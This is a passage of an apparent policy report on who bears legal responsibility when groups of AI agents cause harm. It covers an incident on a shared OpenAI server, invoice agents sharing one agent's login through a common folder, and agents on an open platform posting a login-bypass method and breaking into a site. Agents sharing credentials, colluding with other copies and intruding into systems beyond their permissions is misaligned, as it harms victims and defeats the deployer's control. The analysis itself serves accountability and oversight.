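OpenAI developed the agents, deployed them and operated the shared server, so deciding which company should answer for the damage doesn't require working out which agent did what. The maker of the server software would share the blame only if the software failed to do what the maker promised, and as far as METR knows, it was never designed to keep users apart.

It is harder to determine what the company knew, because word of the first message board never reached its leaders. Counting only the leaders' knowledge would let a company protect itself by keeping them uninformed, but counting every employee's knowledge could make one overlooked alert look like recklessness. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to an incident like this. Such a warning would make the attack easier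 to foresee, though a court would need to know how specific it was and who received it.

#### A customer's deployment

Suppose a company uses 50 agents to process invoices, and they begin sharing one agent's login through a common folder. The company set the permissions and chose the folder, so it should bear some responsibility. But it may not know that the model learned in training to look for other agents and share access with them, which only the developer can easily find out.

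One reasonable division of responsibility would have the developer test how copies of its model behave together and disclose the results, and have the customer set the agents' permissions and instructions and monitor what they do. A customer that ignored a clear warning from the developer would then be more to blame than one that never received a warning.

The UK test described earlier shows how the roles can overlap. AISI set the conditions and wrote the faulty instructions, while Anthropic trained the model that caused most of the trouble. GitHub hosted the messages but had no part in the test.

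#### An open platform

Responsibility is hardest to assign on a site such as Moltbook. Suppose one person's agent posts a method for getting past a login, a second person's agent posts a list of vulnerable sites, and a third person's agent breaks into one of them. The third owner, the obvious person to hold responsible, may have given the agent sensible instructions, and the other two may not have been reckless either. Under a rule that judges each user separately, the victim might be able to claim only against the developer.

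The platform's owner can see all three posts and could remove them, limit their spread, or require every agent's account to name a responsible person. But it may not know whether any agent has used the method. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, though it is unsettled whether this covers posts agents write.

| Setting | Developer | Deployer | Owner of the shared platform |
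|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own test | Training and the model's tendencies | Tasks, isolation and monitoring; usually the same company | Often the same company |
| Customer's deployment | Testing groups of copies and warning customers | Permissions, instructions and monitoring | Often the customer |
| Open platform | Tendencies shared by copies with different owners | Each owner's instructions and permissions | Identity checks, ranking and removal of posts |
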